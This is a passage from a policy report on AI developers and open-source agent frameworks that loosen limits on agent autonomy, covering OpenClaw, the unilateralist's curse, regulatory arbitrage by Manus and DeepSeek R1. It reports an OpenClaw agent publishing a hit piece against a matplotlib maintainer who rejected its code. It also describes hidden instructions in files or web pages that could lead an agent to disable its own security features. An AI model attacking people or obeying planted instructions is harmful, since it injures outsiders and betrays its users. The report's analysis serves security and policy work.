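Repeated delays could erase a lead. The waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require could delay a leader by up to 45 days per model. If followers were not delayed, a four-month lead would disappear with the third model, and an eight-month lead with the sixth. Followers might slow down too, if part of their progress comes from copying the leaders, as American developers allege. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian adds that nobody consulted in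 Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, so the fear of followers may prevent a pause even when the measured lag would allow one.

Open-ended limits on access are easier to break, because a follower needs only to reach the level that the leaders consider dangerous. Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release in April 2026. In September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level. That developer competes with Z.ai, and Epoch AI's broader cyber index puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 level with closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier, which would be before Mythos Preview appeared. Z.ai had therefore caught up in at most one skill within five months, but that would be enough to undermine a restriction on that skill.

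Limits on autonomy itself give the leaders the least protection, because a follower can drop them without waiting for its models to catch up. Its agents can skip the approval step even with an older model, provided that the model is reliable enough for the job. An investigator can use the capability lag to judge which jobs those are.

### Verdicts

The assessments below use evidence up to early December 2026. Meta, xAI and Perplexity look most like mavericks, but none qualifies because there is no evidence that any of them broke a limit other developers shared.

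| Company | Gain from allowing more autonomy | Harm it would bear | Weight to move others | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Users and builders worldwide | Moderate: high market value, but harm is hard to trace | High in cyber and coding | Strongest case: it published what rivals restrict by registration |
| Moonshot | Users, then licence income | Uncertain; harm is hard to trace | High in coding | Probable maverick |
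| DeepSeek | Users won by very low prices | Uncertain; harm is hard to trace | High on price, lower on long tasks | Maverick on price; unproven on autonomy |
| Instinct | A place in a market that giants want | Low at first, higher since its funding | High, if it prompted Meta's release | Possible maverick; its agent's limits are unknown |
| Meta | An early lead in personal agents | High | High | Fails: it dropped only its own limit |
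| xAI | Customers of the leading laboratories | Uncertain | High | Fails: no shared limit on autonomy shown to be broken |
| Perplexity | Users who want tasks done unattended | Uncertain | Uncertain | Fails: no shared limit shown |
| Alibaba | Cloud customers | High | Moderate; some of its best models stay closed | Unproven |
| Xiaomi | Sales of phones and cars | High | Uncertain | Unproven |
| Mistral | Users and builders | Low to moderate | No evidence that it has moved rivals | Unproven |

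## Assessing hobbyists and open-source agent frameworks

Each company assessed so far has managers who decide how much autonomy its agents get. An open-source agent framework splits that decision among the company that makes the model, the volunteers who write the framework and the people who install it. A company may therefore limit autonomy in its own products while other people run the same model without those limits.

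### How a framework makes a restrained model autonomous

When an agent framework calls a model directly, the model still refuses requests its developer trained it to refuse, but the framework has no approval steps unless its builders add them.

OpenClaw, an open-source framework that spread quickly in early 2026, is a convenient example. Its core is the Gateway, a program that runs continuously on a machine the user controls. *What is OpenClaw?* explains that the Gateway receives messages from apps such as WhatsApp, passes them to the model, runs any tools the model calls and sends back the reply.

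Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) describes a typical job, in which the agent checks a mailbox for security notices and sends its user a Telegram message when one concerns a product the user runs. If it checks every half-hour, it does so 48 times a day without anyone prompting it. At each check, the framework calls the model and gives it the instruction and notes from earlier checks. The model replies with a request to open the mailbox, and the framework opens it and returns the new messages. If the model identifies a relevant notice, the framework sends the Telegram message.

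| Component | What it does | Who decides in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses the next step | The provider trains it; the user picks which one to use |
| Loop | Runs the chosen step, returns the result and repeats | The maintainers write it; anyone can alter the code |
| Memory | Keeps notes and transcripts between sessions | The maintainers choose the format; the user holds the files |
| Tools | Run commands, edit files, browse and send messages | The maintainers and authors of add-ons supply them; the user installs them |
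| Permissions | Determine which actions need approval | The maintainers set the default; the user can tighten it |
| Schedule | Starts work when nobody has sent a message | Setup creates one check every 30 minutes; the user can change or delete it |

The provider can also influence the schedule. In April 2026, OpenClaw's default interval was 30 minutes, but it was an hour for people who signed in through Anthropic.

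Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist at IBM, argued in IBM's *OpenClaw* that the project challenged the common belief that an agent works well only if one provider controls its model, memory, tools and security. An investigator asking who made an agent autonomous may therefore find several answers. If an agent deletes files without asking, the user may have switched approvals off, kept the maintainers' default, or granted a permission weeks earlier. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, warns that a permission can stay valid across sessions and cover later actions the user did not expect.

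### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

Hobbyists had most of these components in 2023. On 30 March, Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to break a user's goal into smaller tasks and carried them out by browsing the web and handling files. At about the same time, the investor Yohei Nakajima published BabyAGI, a short script that kept a list of tasks. The model did the first task, added any new ones that followed from it, and reordered the list. Someone set up a version of Auto-GPT called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. Both Auto-GPT and BabyAGI were promoted as assistants that could finish a whole project from a one-line goal.

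Early open-source agents mostly failed because the models were too unreliable for long jobs. In *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, Gary Marcus recalls that Auto-GPT got stuck in loops, invented facts and ran up large model-usage bills, and that people had largely forgotten it by the end of 2023. Small error rates compound over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish a ten-step job about 35 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish it about 90 per cent of the time.

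A framework's harmless record is weak evidence that it will stay harmless, because users can make it far more capable by switching to a better model, without changing its code.

### OpenClaw's growth and default permissions

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 as Warelay. He calls it a weekend project in *Introducing OpenClaw*. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's Claude. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January after Anthropic objected, and OpenClaw three days later because he didn't like how Moltbot sounded. Steinberger writes that Anthropic's lawyers asked politely for the first change, but the Russian security magazine Xakep reports in *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026) that the company threatened to sue.

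By the end of January the project had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had drawn two million visitors in a week. By 2 March it had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks. A star is roughly a bookmark, and a fork is a copy of the code under another account, so neither figure measures the number of working agents. The number of forks does show how many people had a copy that Steinberger could not withdraw.

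According to Xakep, Steinberger says he built OpenClaw in a few weeks by having AI write the code, without much testing or attention to security. The agent is allowed by default to run commands on the user's machine without approval, according to the May 2026 version of OpenClaw's security guide. The maintainers describe this as an intentional choice for users' convenience, not a vulnerability, because they assume one trusted person controls each installation. They write that no setup is "perfectly secure" and advise users to start with the least access that works.

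The assumption of one trusted user is reasonable for the person who gives the orders, but the agent also reads strangers' emails and web pages. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) calls such agents insecure by default because they combine untrusted material, independent action, add-ons and privileged access in one loop. The maintainers usually close reports of planted instructions misleading the agent unless the attack also got past a control such as a login or a sandbox (a closed-off area for running programs). This is a consistent definition of a software bug, but it leaves out the failures most likely to make a user's agent act against someone else.

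### Security failures and Moltbook

Early installations also had more conventional security faults. Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln checked several dozen that he could reach over the internet and found eight with no protection. The Gateway trusted connections that appeared to come from its own machine, and a badly configured server could make internet traffic look local. An intruder could then read private conversations, steal passwords and run commands. One user had publicly exposed the means to take over their Signal messaging account. According to Xakep, other researchers found thousands of exposed installations and hundreds of malicious add-ons.

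Similar trust in local connections contributed to the flaw CVE-2026-25253. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) explains that a victim who clicked a malicious link sent the attacker the token that authorised control of the agent, and the attacker could then run any program on the victim's machine. The agent's notes were often unencrypted, so anyone who broke in could read them too.

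Other attacks remain hypothetical. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that OpenClaw usually has the same privileges as its user and can change its own code. In theory, an instruction hidden in a file or web page could lead the agent to disable its own security features. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) describes how memory and scheduling could make such an attack worse, because a planted instruction may outlast the session in which the agent read it.

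Moltbook is a forum where AI agents read one another's messages and only agents are supposed to post, while people watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta now owns it. Early reports counted 157,000 users and then more than 770,000 active agents by the end of the month. These figures are a poor measure of how many agents took part, because the forum at first had no way to check that a poster was an AI. Marcus describes agents discussing how to automate phones, and one that claimed to have a sister. Binns (2026), in *OpenClaw and Moltbook*, argues that the phenomenon was less new than it felt. For an investigator, the content of the posts matters less than the possibility that a stranger could use any of them to pass instructions to an agent with access to someone's email.

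### Later maintenance

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and the project passed to a foundation. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August. Help Net Security calls it the largest update in the project's history and reports that the installer now stops a network installation that would leave OpenClaw open to anyone. This addresses the kind of exposure O'Reilly found. The update also lets several people share an agent, though the maintainers warn that the sharing controls are not a security boundary.

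The September 2026 version of OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes several ways to isolate the agent, including containers without network access and temporary cloud machines. But by default, the sandbox is still off and commands still run without approval. Development continued with OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), and on 4 December Foroudian's *OpenClaw open-source AI agent platform* still recommended OpenClaw to businesses for scheduled tasks and running code.

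### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month, as a volunteer. In Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), he explains that a surge of poor AI-written code had strained the maintainers, so they required a person who understood the code to take part in every submission. On 10 February 2026, an agent under the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change that would supposedly make one operation 36 per cent faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project had reserved the task for people.

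According to Longterm Wiki, the agent published a blog post about Shambaugh within about 40 minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the post accused him of discrimination and hypocrisy, and that the agent later apologised. The news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. In a follow-up kept by the AI Incident Database, he wrote that another AI appeared to have invented them.

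The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. The operator had run OpenClaw in a sandbox with separate accounts, which protected the operator's data but not Shambaugh. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see all of the agent's activity. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

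Outsiders can't check how much of the attack the operator prompted, so the case is better evidence of harm to an outsider than of an agent acting entirely alone. It is also an extreme case for the incentive test, because an operator nobody can identify expects to face no consequences.

### Why diffuse actors differ from a maverick firm

A competition authority can stop a company from buying a maverick, but buying one has much less effect when anyone may copy its code. The code for OpenClaw is under the permissive MIT licence, so others could keep using their copies after OpenAI hired OpenClaw's author, Steinberger. Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on OpenClaw that do not depend on his goodwill.

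Suing is also difficult. Harm from one agent may involve the framework's maintainers, the author of an add-on, the operator and the company that supplied the model, and each can blame another. The operator, who often made the last decision, may be anonymous or have few assets. The MIT licence disclaims liability for the software.

In a merger case, an investigator can study one firm's costs and ask when it would stop being disruptive. Here, thousands of people decide separately, for reasons that include curiosity, convenience and reputation, so there is no single decision to predict or prevent. Some will continue after the project's author loses interest. The maintainers' choice of default settings comes closest to a central decision. If they made the agent require approval before running commands, anyone could undo the change, but many users would probably leave it alone. Authorities can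 also act on users, as in March 2026, when the Chinese government restricted state agencies, state-owned companies and banks from using OpenClaw.

OpenClaw does not qualify as a maverick on the evidence so far, because developers had no common rule on approvals for it to break. But if the large developers agreed on such a rule, OpenClaw's users could ignore it immediately.

### The unilateralist's curse

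The incentive test explains why people with little to lose take risks with other people's safety. But a harmful release can be likely even when everyone involved cares only about the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty countries, each able to cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh them and goes ahead, affecting all twenty.

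The same can happen with software. Suppose that releasing a certain agent would do more harm than good, and that *N* people could each release it. Everyone estimates its value with some random error and releases it if the estimate is positive. If each has a probability *q* of wrongly judging the release safe, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one releases it is

**1 − (1 − q)ᴺ**

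If each of 20 people has a 5 per cent chance of releasing the agent in error, the probability that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. The probability that at least one releases it is therefore about 64 per cent.

| People able to release | If each has a 5% chance of error | If each has a 1% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

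Bostrom and colleagues compare this with an auction in which bidders estimate the value of the same object. Even if the average estimate is right, the winner is likely to pay too much, because the highest bidder is whoever overestimated most. Similarly, the most optimistic person decides whether a release happens. Making people pay for all the harm they cause would not remove the problem, since the people in the model already count all of that harm and still misjudge whether the release is worthwhile.

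Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They could pool their information, hold a vote or follow an existing law. Someone who can't consult the others can demand stronger evidence before acting. In the example, each of the 20 would have to cut their chance of error from 5 per cent to about 0.26 per cent to bring the group's risk back to 5 per cent.

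### Where independence fails

Real developers read the same forums and use the same models, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all 20 always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a release would be only 5 per cent. If they formed four groups of five, each sharing one judgment, it would be about 19 per cent. But a shared mistake is worse because many people act on it together. For example, a dangerous default setting in a popular framework affects every user who keeps it.

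Developers also watch one another. A hobbyist who sees that 19 capable people have declined to release an agent has a reason to doubt their own optimism. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes this point about actors who learn from others' inaction. The inference works only if the others considered the idea and rejected it, which is hard to know when most hobbyists work unseen. Once someone does release the agent, other developers may follow because they feel that holding back no longer prevents anything.

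The chance of error also varies from person to person, which raises the risk of a release. If 19 people would never release the agent and one certainly would, the average chance is still 5 per cent, but the release is certain. Bostrom and colleagues also note that people who think an idea is bad may never acquire the ability to carry it out. Those able to release an autonomous agent are therefore likely to be more enthusiastic about it than programmers in general.

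The 64 per cent figure is thus an illustration, and an investigator should not use it as a forecast. A better estimate would start with how many people could make the release, how many separate judgments they represent, and whether any of them have already said they will go ahead.

The argument also assumes that the release is harmful. If it is beneficial, it helps that many people can act alone, because excessive caution by a few won't prevent it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* holds that acting alone has usually served society well. Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissidents have often brought progress and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, presumably against the judgment of most of his colleagues. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars of earlier times may have deferred too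 much to authority for other reasons. Neither reply shows whether acting alone does more good than harm with AI agents, but the formula still gives a person acting alone a reason to check their judgment against other people's.

### What still limits open-source agents

Publishing an agent's code lets outsiders inspect it for faults in a way they can't with a closed agent. Researchers could trace OpenClaw's misplaced trust in local connections to the design of the Gateway, and GitLab lists other faults, including one that let an add-on write files outside its own folder. However, publishing a fault also shows attackers where to look, and people who run their own copies have to install the fix themselves.

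Maintainers and other companies also add safeguards. According to a July 2026 version of OpenClaw's documentation, only the owner may use the scheduling tool through a chat, and no setting can change this rule. The software includes a command that checks an installation for dangerous settings. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes NemoClaw, which limits the files an agent can reach and requires the operator's approval before the agent contacts an unlisted site.

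Most of these measures are optional and protect the operator more than anyone else. NemoClaw's list of permitted sites includes GitHub, where the agent that attacked Shambaugh had its account, so NemoClaw might not have prevented the attack. Protecting other people would require safeguards on what an agent publishes or sends, even when its operator has no objection.

A company that runs its model on its own computers can still block users, and Anthropic has restricted the use of Claude with OpenClaw. Because OpenClaw's default model was Claude, a single company could affect many users at once. The operator in the matplotlib case weakened this control by spreading the work over several providers, none of which saw enough to recognise a pattern. An operator who runs an open-weight model at home avoids the control completely.

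## Assessing firms that choose a lax jurisdiction

A company with offices, investors and paying customers can't hide the way an anonymous operator can, but it can try to put itself under weaker rules by choosing where to incorporate, train or deploy its models. This is called regulatory arbitrage. If it works, a developer could set up somewhere lax, drop the limits its rivals keep under government pressure, and still sell to the same customers. Whether it works depends on whether a rule applies based on where the company is incorporated, where it trains its models or where it deploys them.

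### Four locations and the rules that attach to them

An AI company may incorporate in one country, train its models in a second, host them on computers in a third and serve users everywhere else.

| Location | Main rules that attach to it | What moving it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Company law, tax, limits on foreign investment | May open the way to new investors; rules on users stay the same |
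| Training | Controls on exports of chips and technology | May ease access to chips; what engineers built earlier keeps its origin |
| Hosting | Data-transfer rules, chip controls, duties on cloud companies | May change who can inspect or switch off the computers |
| Users | The EU AI Act, China's rules on public AI services | Nothing, unless the company gives up those users |

Whether the EU AI Act applies to a firm depends mainly on where its users are. Article 2, which ETO AGORA reproduces, covers anyone who sells a general-purpose model or an AI system in the EU, wherever the seller is established. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, it also covers foreign providers "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A recital, one of the introductory passages that help courts interpret the law, refers more narrowly to output *intended* for use there.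 Suppose an agent run from Singapore writes a report for a client in Jakarta, who forwards it to Paris without telling anyone. The agent's provider could fall under the article's wording but would not fall under the recital's.

Some of the EU AI Act's duties are not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The National Law Review reports that it moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Slovenian regulator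 AKOS. The high-risk duties therefore did not yet bind anyone in 2026, which is relevant if an investigator suspects a firm of leaving Europe that year to avoid them.

The American state laws on frontier models also depend little on where a company incorporates. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500m. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state. A developer that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Texas would probably still be subject to both laws as long as it kept its customers in both states.

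*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes China's binding rules on generative AI, which since 2023 have required security assessments and content reviews before a model goes into service. The rules cover services offered to the public in China, including agents, and exempt products that the Chinese public can't use. A Beijing company that serves only users abroad therefore avoids these rules without moving. China's controls on investment and technology exports reach further because they can depend on where engineers developed the technology.

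### Testing a suspected case

Relocation alone proves little, since firms also move for customers, staff and tax. Three checks help to identify arbitrage:

1. Find the rule the firm avoided, and confirm that it applied to the firm, or soon would have.
2. Compare the firm's conduct before and after the move. If its agents ask for approval as often as before and go through the same tests, only its legal exposure has changed.
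3. Check whether it still serves customers under the stricter rule. If it does, a rule that attaches to users still binds it.

A firm can also seek more lenient treatment without relocating. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might get round the EU AI Act, cites earlier work by the legal scholar Sandra Wachter on firms that add a "token" human to an AI system to avoid liability. If that person approved every action without reading it, the agent would be as autonomous as before, even if the firm's legal position improved. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that providers will compare national sandboxes (schemes for testing AI under a regulator's supervision) and favour those that suit them. The second check catches both practices because it is based on what the agent does.

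### Manus, from Beijing to Meta and back

Manus, a general-purpose agent that carries out long tasks such as market research with little supervision, appeared in March 2025. According to a chronology published by the legal directory Chambers, engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, a company founded in April 2022, built the early version. TechNode (2025) reported that the business also had a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., dating from August 2023, about a year and a half before Manus appeared.

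That spring the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75m investment in Manus. The US Treasury reportedly began examining whether the deal fell under new limits on American investment in foreign AI (Malay Mail, 2025). In June co-founder Zhang Tao confirmed that the company's headquarters was now in Singapore. TMTPost reported in July that the company had moved more than 40 core technical employees there and was laying off staff in China (Zhang, 2025). Manus also stopped serving Chinese customers, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*.

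By December 2025 Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and said its annual recurring revenue had passed $100m. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which press reports put at between $2bn and $3bn.

China's commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would assess whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with Chinese law. In March the authorities restricted two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reported the decision in one sentence and gave no reasons. The parties could not appeal,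 because Chinese law makes these decisions final.

An American company had bought a Singaporean one, so China's authority over the deal was not obvious. Chambers reconstructs China's likely argument from the Foreign Investment Law, which covers investment made "directly or indirectly" in the country, and from the order, which referred to the Manus "project" instead of the Singapore company's shares. Officials could thus treat the product, the technology and the team as a single continuing project that began in Beijing and was about to come under American control. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, likewise expects Chinese regulators to look at where a business developed its technology and where its key people have ties, whatever country its holding company is in. Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", which may have been true of the laws of Singapore and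 the United States.

China also had practical ways to apply pressure, because two founders and the original company were in the country. Kam (2026) notes in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge* that Beijing treats founders and engineers as part of the technology because they carry the knowledge with them.

Undoing the purchase took months. Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026) reported that Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June. Early investors, including Tencent, planned to buy the company back for $2bn, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In late August Manus deleted some of the data its users had created since the sale, and on 1 September it resumed independent operations. UDN's *拓陸市場？Manus創始人肖弘在北京成立新公司*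 reports that Manus had not announced how it and Meta divided their intellectual property. Meta had already built Manus's technology into some of its products, so outsiders can't tell how much of that technology Meta gave back.

Manus recovered quickly after China blocked its sale to Meta. It released version 2.0 at the end of September, along with Cue, an app for building personal agents that competes with Meta's Muse. In October it raised more than $500m, and earlier press reports had valued it at $4bn, about twice Meta's offer, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*. The prohibition therefore left Meta with an independent competitor, though China acted for security reasons, not to protect competition.

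### Whether Manus was escaping AI rules

The timing suggests that Manus moved to Singapore mainly for access to capital. An American rule that took effect in January 2025 restricts some US investment in Chinese AI, and Manus moved soon after taking money from Benchmark. As a Singaporean company, Manus would also look safer to later American investors and buyers.

Access to chips is a less convincing explanation. Fortune (2026) suggests that a Singaporean company could more easily obtain advanced Nvidia processors, which the United States keeps from Chinese firms. Manus denied that this was the reason and said it didn't need such chips because it did not develop large language models. This is plausible because Manus built its agent on other firms' models, although running an agent for millions of people still requires computing power.

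China's AI rules probably mattered least. They had been in force since 2023, so they were not a new burden in 2025. They may have made a Chinese launch harder, because Manus ran partly on Anthropic's Claude, which was not available for public services in China. But Manus had a domestic alternative through a partnership with the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, announced in March 2025. Manus's market was also becoming less attractive, as monthly users fell from 20 million in March to about 10 million in May while ByteDance and Baidu competed for them.

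The move also did not clearly change what the agent did. Manus sold its product as autonomous from the start, while its operations were still in China. ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that it later added agents that work through the messaging app Telegram, but nothing indicates that a Chinese rule had prevented this before. Manus did escape the rules on public AI services in China by giving up its Chinese users. It is now hiring a team to build products for China, and those products will have to comply with the rules.

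Manus thus seems to have moved for capital and then found that the stricter state still had power over it. It does not yet count as a maverick in the sense used for the other start-ups, because there is no evidence that its agent broke a limit its rivals shared.

Observers disagree about how far the case will deter others. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that other start-ups founded in China dropped plans to move abroad in search of investors or partners. Kam cites MicoMind, which distanced itself from American businesses after official warnings. Semafor sides with analysts who think Meta and Manus simply handled the deal badly, and that Singapore remains useful to firms that take both governments' limits into account. Deng reports in *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’* that China's planning agency denied ever telling technology firms to refuse foreign money.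 On either view, the sale to a large American company was the decisive step. Manus had been in Singapore for about six months before that, and China had taken no public action against it.

### Withholding a product and advertising light rules

A firm that can't escape a rule by moving can still refuse to sell where the rule applies. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute with European regulators at the time was over training on users' public posts, which falls under data protection law rather than the AI Act. The licence for Llama 3.2 withheld the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, including developers, but allowed Europeans to use other firms' products that contained them. Meta trained the models and released them elsewhere,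 as it would have done anyway.

Some governments compete for AI companies by promising light rules. The Japanese government says it wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and its 2025 AI law imposes no fines on developers. But a Californian company already benefits from this leniency when it serves Japanese customers, and moving its headquarters to Tokyo would not remove its duties towards European customers.

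Ang (2026), in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, writes that the country presents itself as trustworthy to all sides. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have opened laboratories there, and Tencent has expanded its investment. Companies from rival powers have reasons to want neutral ground, even if the rules there are no lighter than at home.

### What research finds about moving to escape rules

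Research on AI has mostly described opportunities for arbitrage and has not measured how many firms take them. The best measurements come from research on pollution, where economists have long tested whether strict rules drive dirty industries to "pollution havens".

In *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, Hanna (2010) compared American multinationals that the Clean Air Act amendments affected more with those they affected less, using data from 1966 to 1999. The amendments led regulated firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent. The most heavily regulated firms did not favour developing countries, where one might expect the weakest rules. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, Levinson and Taylor (2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in about 130 industries between 1977 and 1986. Net imports grew most in the industries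 whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the average industry, regulatory costs explained a change in net imports equal to about 10 per cent of the total growth in trade.

So strict rules did move some production, but most of it stayed. The figures don't transfer directly to AI. A software company can move more cheaply than a steelworks. But clean-air rules apply to the factory, so a firm that moves its factory to Mexico can sell the same steel in Texas without meeting them. The EU AI Act works more like a safety standard for imported cars, which foreign manufacturers also have to meet. We would therefore expect more movement than in the pollution studies where AI rules depend on where a system is trained or hosted, and less where they depend on where its users are.

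Sales of new digital tokens, like software, can move easily between jurisdictions. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines whether these sales shifted to Europe after the US securities regulator signalled in July 2017 that its rules could apply to them. The study treats a shift as a natural response, because people anywhere could buy the tokens and sellers had little to move. An AI developer with a data centre and several hundred engineers is much less mobile, but a three-person team that rents a model is about as mobile as a token seller.

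### Whether lax places would undo a restraint

OpenAI has warned that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, a claim that also helps companies lobby against strict rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that the lawless rival is largely a myth. It cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls China's 2023 rules "quite heavy-handed", and Chinese analysts who fear that the rules slow domestic firms more than Western ones. This answers the argument about China, but a smaller country could still attract firms with lax rules.

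What a firm would gain by moving to a lax jurisdiction depends on where its customers are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns $80m a year from European users and that complying with the EU AI Act costs it $10m. Moving its headquarters would save none of the $10m, because the Act would still apply. Leaving the European market would save the $10m but lose the $80m. A start-up that would earn $200,000 in Europe but have to spend $1m on compliance will probably stay out of Europe or ignore the law.

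A large developer also needs chips and people. American export controls limit which countries can receive advanced chips, so a government can't create a frontier laboratory merely by repealing its AI laws. Staff can move more easily. Manus moved its core engineers within months, but its founders still had ties to China that the authorities could use. Because large developers depend on big data centres, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records and check that developers meet safety standards. It concedes that without international coordination developers could move their work to less strict places, and that the approach works better for risks from large-scale training and deployment than for other risks.

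Lax jurisdictions pose little threat to a limit on the pace of frontier development, at least while few places have enough chips. A limit on what agents may do without approval is easier to undermine from abroad, because even a small team can leave out the approval step and sell its agent online to Europeans. The EU AI Act would legally apply to the team, but if the team had no office or assets in Europe, regulators might never collect a fine. They would have to act through the companies the team relies on, such as its model provider, cloud host or app store.

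## Testing whether an entrant changed what incumbents did

A developer that sells agents without an approval step from abroad is a maverick only if its rivals respond to it. A release by an incumbent soon afterwards doesn't prove a response, because the large developers release something almost every month. An investigator can test for one in four steps:

1. List what each incumbent had announced before the entrant appeared, with any promised dates.
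2. List what it did afterwards.
3. Note what else changed at about the same time, such as another rival's launch or a new law.
4. Estimate what the incumbent would have done anyway, and attribute at most the difference to the entrant.

The estimate should allow for the incumbent's usual lateness. Suppose an incumbent promises a product for 1 June, and its last few products were each about 20 days late. An entrant appears in May, and the incumbent releases its product on 5 June. That is four days late but 16 days earlier than expected from its record, so the entrant may have hurried the release. The best evidence would be the incumbent's internal launch calendar from before and after the entry. Without it, an investigator has to rely on public statements with known dates.

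Incumbents can respond to an entrant by bringing a release forward, cutting a price, publishing something they had kept secret, testing for less time or giving their agents more autonomy. An entrant may cause one of these changes without the others, and an incumbent that only cuts its prices has not loosened its limits on autonomy.

### The shock of DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights and charged $2.19 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, its comparable model.

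Much of the attention went to a training cost of less than $6m, which DeepSeek had published in December for V3, the model it built R1 from. V3's final training run took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which DeepSeek priced at $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576m. That total excluded earlier research and experiments, and the further training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. It was also based on a rental price, so it didn't show what the company had spent on buying chips.

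Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that people had overreacted. He said the cost of a given quality of model had been falling roughly fourfold each year, and that R1 was on the same curve. On that trend, a model that cost $20m to train would cost about $10m six months later. He did see DeepSeek's arrival as new, because until then only three to five companies, all American, could build models at or near the frontier. Amodei runs a rival company, so he had a reason to play R1 down, but DeepSeek's own accounting confirms that the $6m was not the full cost.

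On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, which cut its market value by nearly $600bn, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. The Nasdaq fell about 3 per cent. Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) reported that some energy companies' shares fell too. Share prices reflect what investors expect, and many feared that developers would now need fewer chips. But the developers didn't scale back their plans. Within two weeks Microsoft had reaffirmed its plan to spend $80bn on data centres that financial year, and Alphabet had announced $75bn of capital spending for 2025.

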